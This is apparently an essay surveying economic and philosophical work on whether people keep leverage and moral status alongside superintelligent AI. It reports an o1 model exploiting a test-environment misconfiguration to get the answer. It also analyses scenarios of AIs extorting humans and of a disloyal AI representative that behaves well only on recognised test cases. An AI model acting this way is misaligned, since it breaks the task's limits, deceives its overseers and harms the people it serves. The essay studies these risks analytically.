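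The argument works because computing power limits what AI can do but isn't something people need to live. Both AI and people need energy, however, and Smith conceded that if energy could be turned into computing power easily enough, it might be profitable to starve humans in order to run more AI. He thought this unlikely, partly because chip factories are expensive for reasons other than energy and partly because governments would probably step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had described only a possibility, and he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

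Even where comparative advantage holds, it does not guarantee a minimum wage. Matthew Barnett (2025) pointed out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that people could still earn too little to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that nothing guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) that nothing guarantees any particular division of the gains.

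Barnett expects low wages because land and some other resources are scarce and investment can't create more of them. Suppose AI multiplies both labour and capital by 100 while the supply of land stays fixed. In a standard economic model in which land accounts for a tenth of output, wages would fall by 37%, and technology would have to improve by 58% to offset this. Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough for many years, but not forever. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. In an economy of humans alone, wages cannot stay so low because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. If AIs could do all the same work, labour would not become scarce and wages could stay below subsistence.

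Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides are free not to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) uses David Ricardo's original example, in which England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both do better by specialising than by making everything themselves. But if England could conquer Portugal and decide what its people produced, the theory would no longer show that the Portuguese benefited. Horses were in that position because they never chose to work for their owners and could not leave. A commenter says the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959.

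An AI could also lose more than it gained by employing people. Another commenter compares this to a toddler offering to cook dinner with expensive ingredients. An adult might turn the offer down even if the toddler worked for nothing, because the toddler would need supervision and might waste the food.

In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means that θ, AI's independence from humans, is below 1, but θ must also be low enough for AI to give up the share of resources that people need. If the whole economy looked like Smith's example, AI could produce $2,000 without humans and $2,200 with them, so θ would be about 0.91 and AI would give up at most 9% of the resources. Humans need 20% when s, the factor by which AI has made resources more productive in human hands, is 5. A 9% share would be enough only if s were above 11. Smith's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that people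 will have something to sell, but a weak reason to expect that they can live well on the proceeds.

### Competition between AIs

The bargains above assume that the AI population negotiates as one party. If several AIs wanted humans as partners, they might bid against each other. In the version of the model where humans can work with only one AI, bidding raises the human share to 1 − θ, where an AI does no better by winning than by losing. In the worked example with θ at 0.5, humans would get half of the resources and a payoff of 0.92, whereas an AI with nearly all the bargaining weight and no competitors would have given them 10% of the resources.

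Competition among AIs therefore makes up for humans' low bargaining weight, but not for the AIs' independence from humans. If θ rose to 0.85, no AI would offer more than 15%, and humans would fall below the baseline however many AIs were bidding. At θ = 1, the highest bid would be zero. The AIs also might not compete. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Meanwhile, people would often have to compete with one another, and suppliers who can undercut each other keep little of the value of what they supply.

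### If humans become cheap to keep

A much larger economy could keep everyone comfortable using a tiny fraction of its resources. In *Life after work*, a post on the company Mechanize's blog, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people can also live on investment returns.

Growth reduces the alignment that humans need. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, s is 5 when κ is 1, 50 when κ is 10 and 500 when κ is 100. The share required for the baseline then falls from 20% to 2% and then to 0.2%, while the lower bound on alignment stays at 0.24. If human productivity rose even faster, the bound would fall. At κ = 100 and s = 5,000, it would be only 0.03, so an AI that cared about people slightly might look after them very well.

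If an AI doesn't care about humans at all, it makes no difference how little it would give up to spare them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 0.000000045% of their energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't pay unless he wanted to. Yudkowsky estimates that keeping all human bodies running takes only about 800 gigawatts, so an AI that cared could do it without a large solar system.

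People need land, food and energy, and there are also physical limits to how far technology can reduce these needs. Mohseni therefore treats how little people need as a reason to doubt the premise that the AI's use for resources will keep outgrowing human needs, and accepts that the premise could be false.

Yudkowsky thinks that AIs will not be content with a limited amount of resources. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he argues that training AIs to do this makes them persistent. If one company built an easygoing AI, it or a competitor would later build a more profitable one. Even a lazy AI, he adds, might build a successor that was not lazy. His example of persistence is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. During a hacking test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a configuration error in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the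 program that would reveal the answer.

The incident shows a model going to unexpected lengths to finish a task, but that is different from wanting ever more resources. Yudkowsky's argument about commercial competition is stronger because it doesn't require every AI to be insatiable. A few insatiable AIs could take the resources the others left alone, unless somebody stopped them.

### If AI leaves humans alone

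An AI that doesn't need humans might have no reason to hurt them either. Replying to a critic of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argued that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less important. Few people today see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans, but if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

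Barnett recognised that wild animals are a less comforting comparison, because people destroy their habitats without meaning them any harm. He expected humans to fare better because they can negotiate, keep agreements and perhaps enhance themselves. AIs might also adopt norms against harming weaker agents, since today's strongest AI may be weak compared with later ones.

Mohseni accepts part of this argument. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, δ is 0, and people keep their baseline even if nobody will trade with them. But δ can be above 0 without any hostility. If AIs outbid people for land and energy, humans lose some of what they had. Barnett himself described this in his 2025 essay on wages, in which a growing population of AIs pushes up the price of land until some people can't earn enough to buy food. He didn't conclude that they would starve, because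 they might receive dividends, benefits or charity. But like the bookkeeper's dividend, this income would depend on rules or on somebody's goodwill.

Barnett also argued that even if AIs extorted money from people, humans would not end up worse off than if AI had never existed, because an economy with AIs would produce so much more. He said he hadn't fully defended this view, and the worked example shows why it needs more support. In that example, the AI's output nearly doubles as a result of the bargain, but the human payoff ends up 38% below the baseline.

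Barnett's critic described a worse case, in which the same AI or another could demand a much larger sum after people had paid once. As war became less damaging to the AIs and humans had less to offer, the AIs might eventually offer people a painless death if they didn't resist. Both sides would still prefer this to war, and a bargain guarantees nothing more. Barnett's optimism is reasonable if AIs want few of the things that people need, but the AIs' greater productivity does not by itself give people a share of what they produce.

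### What the model assumes

Mohseni's claim that the required alignment approaches perfection depends on the AI having insatiable goals. Several of Mohseni's other results do not, including the limit on exchange, the harm that a strong bargainer can do, and the requirement that an AI care enough to accept correction. When Mohseni solved the model with goals whose value grows with capability, 42% of the parameter combinations required alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. When their value did not grow with capability, none required alignment in that range, though 63% still required some alignment.

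The choice of bargaining rule matters less. The usual mathematical justification for Nash's rule does not apply because the AI's output jumps when humans reach the sustaining share, so Mohseni uses the rule as a modelling choice. Two other rules gave similar results for AIs that hardly need humans. One equalises each side's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and the other equalises the gains themselves. For θ above 0.8, the median alignment required was between 0.96 and 0.98 under all three rules.

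Mohseni assumes without proof that more capable AIs will become more independent, that human threats will do them proportionally less damage, and that they will gain bargaining weight and become able to do people more harm. These assumptions are plausible for an AI that can do all human work and run its own supply chain of chips, power and robots, but they could fail. For example, new tasks that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case θ need not reach 1. The model also doesn't specify how quickly any of this would happen, and its separate results on commitment and concealed capability suggest that humans might not know when their position was about to weaken.

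Benchmark scores would be a poor guide to that moment because the condition for exchange does not depend on capability. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people.

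## How work, taxes, force and votes give people leverage, and how AI weakens it

Ordinary people have leverage even over employers and governments that don't care about them, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes the leverage people use deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, from a less visible kind that exists because institutions depend on human labour. A government collects less tax and fields a weaker army if its citizens are sick and uneducated, so it has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools even if nobody protests. AI could weaken both kinds of leverage even if the companies and governments that owned it kept control of it.

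### Work and strikes

A strike works because stopping work costs the employer money. When crane operators at a port walk out, ships wait offshore, and the port may find it cheaper to raise wages. If AI could run the cranes the next morning, the port would lose almost nothing. The operators would still have their skills and the right to strike, but striking would achieve little.

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that AI's effect on bargaining power depends on whether it replaces people or augments them by enabling them to do things they couldn't do before. A bulldozer, for example, augments its driver. An employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, but still needs someone to drive it. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has mattered far more than replacement for most of the past two centuries, during which median wages rose more than tenfold.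 When a machine copies what a worker can do, more of the gain goes to the machine's owner. Governments could redistribute that gain, but the recipients would be poorly placed to stop a later cut. He uses "Turing trap" to mean a situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson wants researchers, companies and governments to favour AI that augments workers over AI that replaces them. That would help while there are still gaps in what AI can do, but it's harder to see how it would work with superintelligence. A driverless bulldozer replaces the driver whom an ordinary bulldozer augments, and a company that kept the driver would have higher costs than its competitors. The same invention can also replace one person's skill and augment other people. Satellite navigation made a taxi driver's memorised map of the city less valuable, but it allowed many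 more people to drive taxis.

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that technology gets too much of the blame for slow wage growth. They attribute it to deliberate policy decisions that favoured employers, and recommend strengthening workers' bargaining position. If they are right about the past, better labour law could restore some of the leverage workers have lost. But stronger unions help workers by making it easier to withhold labour together, which works only if the employer needs that labour.

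### What automation could do to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the economy as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. While only people can do some tasks and machines are plentiful for the others, workers are scarce and earn more than machines do. Automation raises output but pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in more machines pushes wages up by making the remaining human work scarcer.

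Workers lose their premium over machines when:

Φ / (1 − Φ) ≥ K / L

Here Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and K / L is capital per worker. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines that can do 61% of tasks. If the amount of capital never changed, the premium would disappear once machines could do 82% of tasks. By then wages would have fallen by 64%, even though output would have risen by 31%. The other 18% of tasks would still require people but couldn't occupy everybody, so some workers would have to compete with machines, which would pull all wages down to what a machine earned. Investors would have to roughly double the amount of capital by that point to keep wages at their starting level.

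Korinek and Suh simulate four paths, with investment responding to automation:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
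| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never the hardest ones | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

The last scenario shows why the speed of automation matters as well as its extent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation, which workers can lose even if some tasks are never automated. A scarce natural resource makes the race harder for workers to win. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals or another fixed resource earn a tenth of the economy's income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and workers lose their premium after 25 years.

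Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would help workers too, but society would lose a growing amount of output. Both protections depend on people having enough political power to make the rules and keep them in place.

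Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He also assumes that AI can do all work but, like Noah Smith, he counts the output lost when computing power is taken from other uses. Suppose replacing a plumber for an hour takes computing power and energy that could otherwise produce $30 of output. An employer would pay the plumber up to $30 for that hour. This cap doesn't rise as more computers make the economy larger, so wages stop growing with output. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. But if wages for this work rose to the cap, employers would automate those jobs too.

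The same reasoning limits labour's share of total income:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Q is all the computing power in the economy, and H is the amount needed to replicate all human work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all existing computers. For eight billion people, H would be roughly 10^26 to 10^28. On the lowest estimate, Q would have to grow 80,000-fold before the limit on labour's share fell to a half. If Q reached 10^54, the long-run maximum Restrepo cites, labour's share would be practically zero.

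Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a small, representative group moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they could produce as much as their old wages. A competitive market puts people where they add most to output, so the group's wages in the AI economy must be at least as high. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone needs land or other scarce inputs that it must compete with the AI economy for. The result also concerns total wages, so workers in some occupations could still lose heavily.

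Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse, while Restrepo finds that they rise, because their models start from different economies. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines are at first much less useful without workers. After full automation, machines are just as productive without them, and wages fall to what people could earn with no machines at all. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power and no scarce input besides labour, so workers have no such advantage to lose. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic because real workers use buildings, vehicles and land.

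The disagreement about wages matters less for bargaining power than the shared conclusion that people would hardly be needed. In the long run of Restrepo's model, a strike by every worker in the world would reduce output only by labour's share of it. If that share were 1%, people could earn good wages and still have almost no leverage from threatening to stop work.

### The labour market in 2026

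Employers still need people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap can reduce workers' leverage later, because beginners become the experienced workers whom employers find hard to replace.

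Programming shows that a large gain on one task can fall far short of replacing a whole job. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Other steps seem to limit releases, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Some of those steps probably need people, but the figures don't show how long that will last.

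AI agents also still need help with longer tasks. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Workers in 2026 therefore still have much of their leverage, but this evidence is about systems well short of superintelligence.

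### Specialist knowledge

People also have leverage when they know something their employer doesn't. A café chain may own the ovens, but the local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat and which supplier delivers on a holiday. The chain can't take this knowledge from her, and loses it if she leaves.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and two local managers to work out who should own the ovens. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, total output is higher when they also own the ovens. A manager who owns her oven can earn something even if talks with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

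AI can weaken this position by turning local knowledge into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who knows that a customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Walmart can now learn such things at its head office from sales records. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, central ownership is sure to produce more if:

λ > 1 + 3α

λ measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates both cafés. α is the fraction of that effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. If α is 0.5, coordination has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5. If she can do little alone and α is 0.1, a factor of 1.3 is enough. Central ownership can win even below these thresholds.

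Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss forces that would favour decentralisation. Industries can become concentrated for many other reasons, so the evidence only weakly supports an effect of AI.

Workers could respond by refusing to share what they know. A surgeon, for instance, might not let the hospital film her operations. This would protect her only if few other surgeons had the same skill, because the hospital needs just one of them to sell it recordings. It can then copy the knowledge as often as it likes, and the surgeon who sold it has less to sell the next year.

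### Consumer spending

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they can punish a company by buying from its rivals. But most of them get their money from work. About 60% of American output goes to workers, so a fall in wages would also reduce people's power as customers.

The need for customers may not give companies a reason to protect workers' incomes. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that if wages fell towards zero, firms could produce more than ever but would have too few customers. He proposes a basic income, public or cooperative ownership of AI, and taxes on AI capital. But demand would collapse in this way only if the owners of AI failed to spend or invest the income that workers lost. They could buy yachts or build more data centres, and other companies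 would sell them the materials. A company also gains nothing by paying $100 in tax so that people can buy $100 worth of its goods, since it has in effect given the goods away.

The economist Anton Korinek has described "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" that could run without people. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business discusses this alongside a scenario he considered with Joseph Stiglitz, in which wealthy people enhance themselves to superhuman intelligence. Unenhanced people lose out in both scenarios because the more productive group gets a growing share of scarce resources. Enhancing an elite first would therefore not preserve ordinary people's leverage as workers and customers. They would have to rely on the elite needing them for something else, or caring about them.

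### Taxes and the comparison with oil states

Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for revenue. They can prosecute a few people who refuse to pay, but they need most people to comply willingly and to earn taxable income. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the historical argument that states offered public education and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A government funded entirely by taxes on AI companies could lose that reason to offer them. It would still need the companies' cooperation, so the companies could gain the leverage that taxpayers lost.

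In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares AGI to coal or oil, because finding and using AGI takes immense wealth and a few actors are likely to control it. A government that lives largely on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call a "rentier state", can pay the army and the rich families whose support it needs and neglect everyone else. Drago fears that AGI will likewise leave powerful actors with no incentive to invest in people. He later developed the idea with Rudolf Laine in a series of essays.

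Most published studies find that resource wealth harms politics, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power.

Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, offers a possible explanation for the difference. In his model, the effect of resource revenue depends on whether institutions limited leaders' discretion before the government came to rely on that revenue. If they didn't, a windfall gives leaders little incentive to create such limits. This gives democracies a reason for hope, but people would have to limit how AI revenue could be used before governments relied on it.

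Democracy is also easier to keep in Norway than it would be in an economy run by superintelligence. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, and they staff its ministries, courts and police. Oil gave the government extra income without replacing these people. A better test would be whether a democracy keeps its citizens' rights for several generations when it needs neither their money nor their work. No country has been in that position, so Norway's success shows only that resource income need not destroy democracy while the country still needs its people's work.

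Redistribution could make the imbalance worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that when people live mainly on state payments, they lose economic leverage over the government while it gains leverage over them. Officials could threaten to stop the bookkeeper's dividend, and she would no longer have taxes to withhold in response.

### Soldiers and police

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. Soldiers and police officers have relatives among the population, so a government that treats people badly enough risks a mutiny. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in December 1989 when the army stopped defending him. Mutinies like this are rare, but the possibility of one restrains rulers who expect to need the army.

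*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could remove this restraint. Autonomous weapons and automated policing would reduce the number of people whose refusal mattered, and AI surveillance could identify protests early enough to stop them. A coup or massacre that once required thousands of willing participants might then require only the few people who could command the machines. That would give them more leverage than any general has today and leave the rest of the population with less than it has now.

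Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the soldiers' discretion. But whoever controlled the training could remove those refusals in an update, whereas a soldier's conscience doesn't come from the government. This protection would work better if several independent bodies had to approve any change.

### Votes

Voting differs from the other sources of leverage because people don't have to be useful to do it. Most pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, yet in many democracies they keep their pensions partly because they vote in large numbers. If voting protects them, it might also protect a whole population without jobs.

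Pensioners, however, have allies in workers, who have parents, expect to grow old, and can strike or refuse to pay taxes if the government abolishes pensions. A fully automated economy would have no working majority to back the people who depend on the state. A government could ignore an election more safely if it didn't need the cooperation of either the winners or the losers, and it might have automated the police as well.

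AI could weaken elections without abolishing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain what existing law means. These politicians might then sign laws that neither they nor voters could assess. Human officials have some discretion when they apply a rule, and a journalist or court can question them about it, but reviewing an automated decision might require another AI. Voters would keep the formal power to replace a government, but they would be less able to tell whether it was doing what they elected it to do.

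Companies, states and social movements can also use influence in one area to gain it in another. A firm that saves money by replacing staff can spend some of it lobbying against rules that protect jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites as a precedent the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Relying on votes to repair losses in the labour market is therefore risky, because employers can use the money they save on wages to win votes for their side.

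### Persuasion and negotiation

Votes and agreements protect people only if they can judge what they are choosing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters more for bargaining because it shows that AI can change what people do with their money as well as what they say they believe.

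In a negotiation, unlike an appeal for donations, each side can compare the offer with what it would get without a deal. A buyer who knows that an identical car costs $20,000 across the street is hard to talk into paying $25,000. Persuasion matters most when people don't know what their alternatives are worth, and a more capable negotiator may have much better information about those alternatives. It could then mislead people about how much the other side needs them without saying anything false.

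Suppose a hospital could replace a night nurse with AI and robots for $30,000 a year, and her next best job pays $20,000. Both would gain from any wage between those figures. If the hospital's AI convinces her that replacing her would cost only $21,000, she may accept $20,500. A negotiator who knew the real cost might have got her $25,000 or more.

### A loyal AI representative

The nurse could have her own AI negotiate for her. It could find out what the robots cost, resist pressure and make credible counteroffers. If it were as capable as the hospital's AI, the nurse's intelligence would matter much less, just as a client with a good lawyer doesn't need to know the law. Such an AI could offset much of an unenhanced person's disadvantage in negotiating skill, and it might be available long before cognitive enhancement.

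A representative couldn't make the hospital need the nurse. If the cost of the robots fell to $22,000, no representative could get her more than that, and if it fell below $20,000, no deal would be possible. In the formal bargaining model, a representative can improve people's bargaining weight but doesn't reduce the other side's independence. It could still help in other ways, such as finding her a better job or coordinating a joint refusal by all the nurses in the region. Joint action would raise her wage only while hospitals still needed at least some of the nurses.

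The quality of representation might also depend on wealth. If the hospital can afford a model that plans further ahead or runs for longer, the nurse's AI may lose the negotiation while seeming to her to have done well. Public provision could narrow the gap, as legal aid does, but the government couldn't be a neutral provider for people negotiating with it.

Making sure the nurse's AI is loyal to her is the harder problem. The company that built it might also sell to the hospital and might benefit if her wage stayed low. She can't tell what the AI intends by talking to it, and she can't follow all its reasoning, particularly if it is far more capable than she is.

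She could instead check the AI's results, for example by having an independent examiner give it practice negotiations for which the examiner already knew the best achievable deal. A disloyal AI might recognise the practice cases and behave well only in those, so the examiner would have to make them indistinguishable from real ones. She could also ask a competing company's AI to criticise each proposed deal. That would help if the competitor had something to gain by exposing a bad one, but two systems with the same hidden bias might agree with each other.

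Detecting disloyalty from real outcomes would require many clients. Suppose that honest negotiations over similar jobs produce wages that vary by about 20% (one standard deviation), and a disloyal AI gives away 5% of its clients' wages. The nurse could not distinguish this loss from bad luck by looking at one contract. Investigators would need to randomly assign about 250 clients to her AI and another 250 to a trustworthy one to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A union or consumer association could organise this comparison, but it would need at least one AI representative it already had good reason to trust, and it would have to repeat the test whenever a developer changed the model.

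## Moral, legal and social status among more capable minds

People who have lost their leverage may still have a claim to good treatment. Doctors, for example, must not experiment on a patient without consent, even if the patient could never punish them. That duty rests on the patient's moral status, and philosophers disagree about whether ordinary people would keep their present moral status once far more capable minds existed.

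### Thresholds and scales

A mouse and a child both count morally in their own right, but most people think the child counts for more. One explanation is that moral status rises with some mental capacity. Another is that it depends on a threshold, and everyone above the threshold has the same status, however great their capacity.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Buchanan (2009) favours a threshold view of moral status. He defines persons as beings who can act for reasons and hold one another accountable, and holds that everyone with enough of this ability has the same status. Adults already differ widely in how well they reason, yet few people think a brilliant judge's life counts for more than a dull neighbour's. Improving someone's reasoning would therefore produce an enhanced person, and Buchanan doubts that it could produce a being with higher moral status. He adds that nobody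 has convincingly described what would qualify a being for higher status, though he accepts that this may only be a failure of imagination.

A threshold based on reasoning doesn't easily account for the status of human beings who fall below it. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, discusses people whose cognitive capacities are no higher than those of the most developed animals. Most people think it is permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody proposes killing one of these human beings to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile the two beliefs. Species membership doesn't explain the difference well, because many people accept abortion and the use of human embryos in circumstances where they would never accept killing an adult.

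This puzzle matters to unenhanced people because they would want superintelligent beings to overlook a huge gap in ability. To justify that request with a threshold, they would have to explain why ability matters so much below it and not at all above it.

### Whether a higher status is possible

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks there probably is a moral status above that of persons. He points out that a threshold for personhood doesn't rule out a higher one. A language school may put everyone with moderate Spanish into the intermediate class, despite small differences between them, and put much better speakers into a higher class. Likewise, all present human abilities might fall within one range, which would explain why persons now have equal status, and beings with abilities far above that range might have a higher status.

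Agar also explains why nobody can describe the next class. If membership depends on a way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do at least some of it, and would already qualify. For instance, someone who properly understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. People who lack the higher kind of reasoning should therefore expect to be unable to describe it.

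Agar argues by induction that there is a moral status higher than that of persons. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning also seems to have no upper limit. Agar thinks it is like mathematics, where there is always more to learn, and unlike English, which no one can know better than all its speakers do collectively. Since the small range of minds we know includes three levels of status, he finds it unlikely that the vast range above us includes no higher ones. He adds that we should defer to sincere, cognitively superior beings about whether they have reached a higher level, just as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

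Three levels of moral status are little evidence for a fourth, as Agar partly concedes. Each step between them depends on a new kind of ability, since animals can suffer and rocks can't, and persons can answer for their conduct in a way that animals can't. This doesn't show that having more of an ability persons already have would create another level. Deferring to superior beings about their own status is also riskier than deferring to mathematicians about mathematics. Mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1, and their rivals can check the proof. Superior beings could gain a great deal by concluding that they outranked everyone else, and ordinary people might be unable to tell whether that conclusion was sincere.

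McMahan looks instead for a new kind of capacity that might raise moral status. He imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that merely augmenting our existing capacities wouldn't raise our status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged as evolution improved simpler capacities in animals, and further improvement might produce other new capacities. For example, supra-persons might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This would guide moral decisions better than empathy does, so it could plausibly matter to moral status.

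Sacrificing a being with a higher status would be harder to justify. McMahan says most people would accept killing one innocent person if it were the only way to stop the murder of enough others. If the number required is about 1,000, he thinks, saving 900 supra-persons could plausibly justify killing one ordinary person, whereas killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he thinks the idea that humans already have the highest possible status is "too congenial to be true" and may reflect self-interest. Supra-persons who decided that they ranked above us could be suspected of self-interest too.

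### What a higher status would permit

Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, his term for beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, even if they always treated everyone exactly as they deserved. His concern is that morality might permit post-persons to experiment on ordinary people, just as it permits researchers to give monkeys fatal diseases to develop treatments for humans, but not to do this to one another. Ordinary people would be useful subjects if post-persons had developed from humans.

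Whether they would be entitled to do so depends on why researchers may not sacrifice people now. The reason may be something about people themselves, such as their ability to reason, which they would keep whoever else arrived, or it may be that nobody ranks above them, which would stop being true. Agar favours the second explanation because we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for human benefit, but these examples fit the first equally well. Carrots can't feel and monkeys can't reason as persons do, so neither example shows whether a being that can reason would lose its protection when a cleverer one appeared. People might therefore keep their present protections even if a higher status existed.

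Agar also doubts that ordinary people would receive enough benefits to make up for the added risk. Doctors wouldn't give a rhesus monkey an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease before they had treated every human patient, even though monkeys suffered in the research. Post-persons might likewise serve their own needs first, and everyone else would have to hope there was enough left for them.

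Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds this comparison flawed because Agar assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone, while people often mistreat animals. A fair comparison would require a world where people had only ever treated animals as morality permits. If morality requires people to compensate animals for harming them, animals in that world might be no worse off for our existence.

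Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it made ordinary people worse off. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that the observer should refuse, because the persons could have rich lives. Post-persons might have even richer ones, and it would be harder to justify sacrificing anyone who became a post-person. In a longer paper, *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he argues that the overall distribution of immunity to permissible harm need not get worse if ordinary people lose some of theirs.

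These replies weaken the case against creating post-persons, but they offer little reassurance to people who remain unenhanced. A person who suffers a loss is still worse off unless compensated, even if someone else's flourishing outweighs that loss. Douglas leaves open how much compensation morality requires.

### An AI that was never human

None of these accounts requires human ancestry for moral status. In Buchanan's account, an AI that could act for reasons and answer for its conduct would be a person with the same moral status as a human, however intelligent it became. By Agar's reasoning, a superintelligence might well be a post-person. McMahan would ask whether it had a morally relevant capacity that people lack, and greater speed or memory probably wouldn't count.

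An AI's moral status is more doubtful than a posthuman's, because a person who becomes more intelligent presumably goes on having experiences, whereas an AI might reason superbly and feel nothing. If moral status requires experience, an AI that felt nothing would have none, and nobody could justify sacrificing a person for its benefit. Agar's induction doesn't settle whether moral status requires experience, because every being with moral status in his examples can feel. McMahan assumes that supra-persons have a greater capacity for well-being than humans, which an unfeeling AI would lack.

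Douglas's argument is also weaker for AI. A new AI adds a valuable life to the world only if its life can go well or badly for it. An enhanced person might gain a higher status, but building a separate AI gives no existing person that benefit. There may therefore be less benefit to weigh against the harm to ordinary people.

If AIs are conscious, equal moral status might still not protect humans well. Some philosophers hold that all sentient beings have the same moral status but that stronger interests deserve more weight. An AI that could suffer far more intensely than a human would then have priority in many conflicts, even though its moral status was no higher. AIs could also gain priority by outnumbering humans. If a company ran a million copies of a conscious AI and each counted as one person, the copies would outweigh a human city of half a million in any choice that depended on helping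 the greater number. A copy that could restart from a backup might lose less by being shut down than a human would by dying, but there is no agreed way to compare the two losses.

### Dignity and equality under the law

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the idea most threatening to humanity's welfare. He argued that equal rights rest on the belief that people share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. He thought enhancement would modify that essence.

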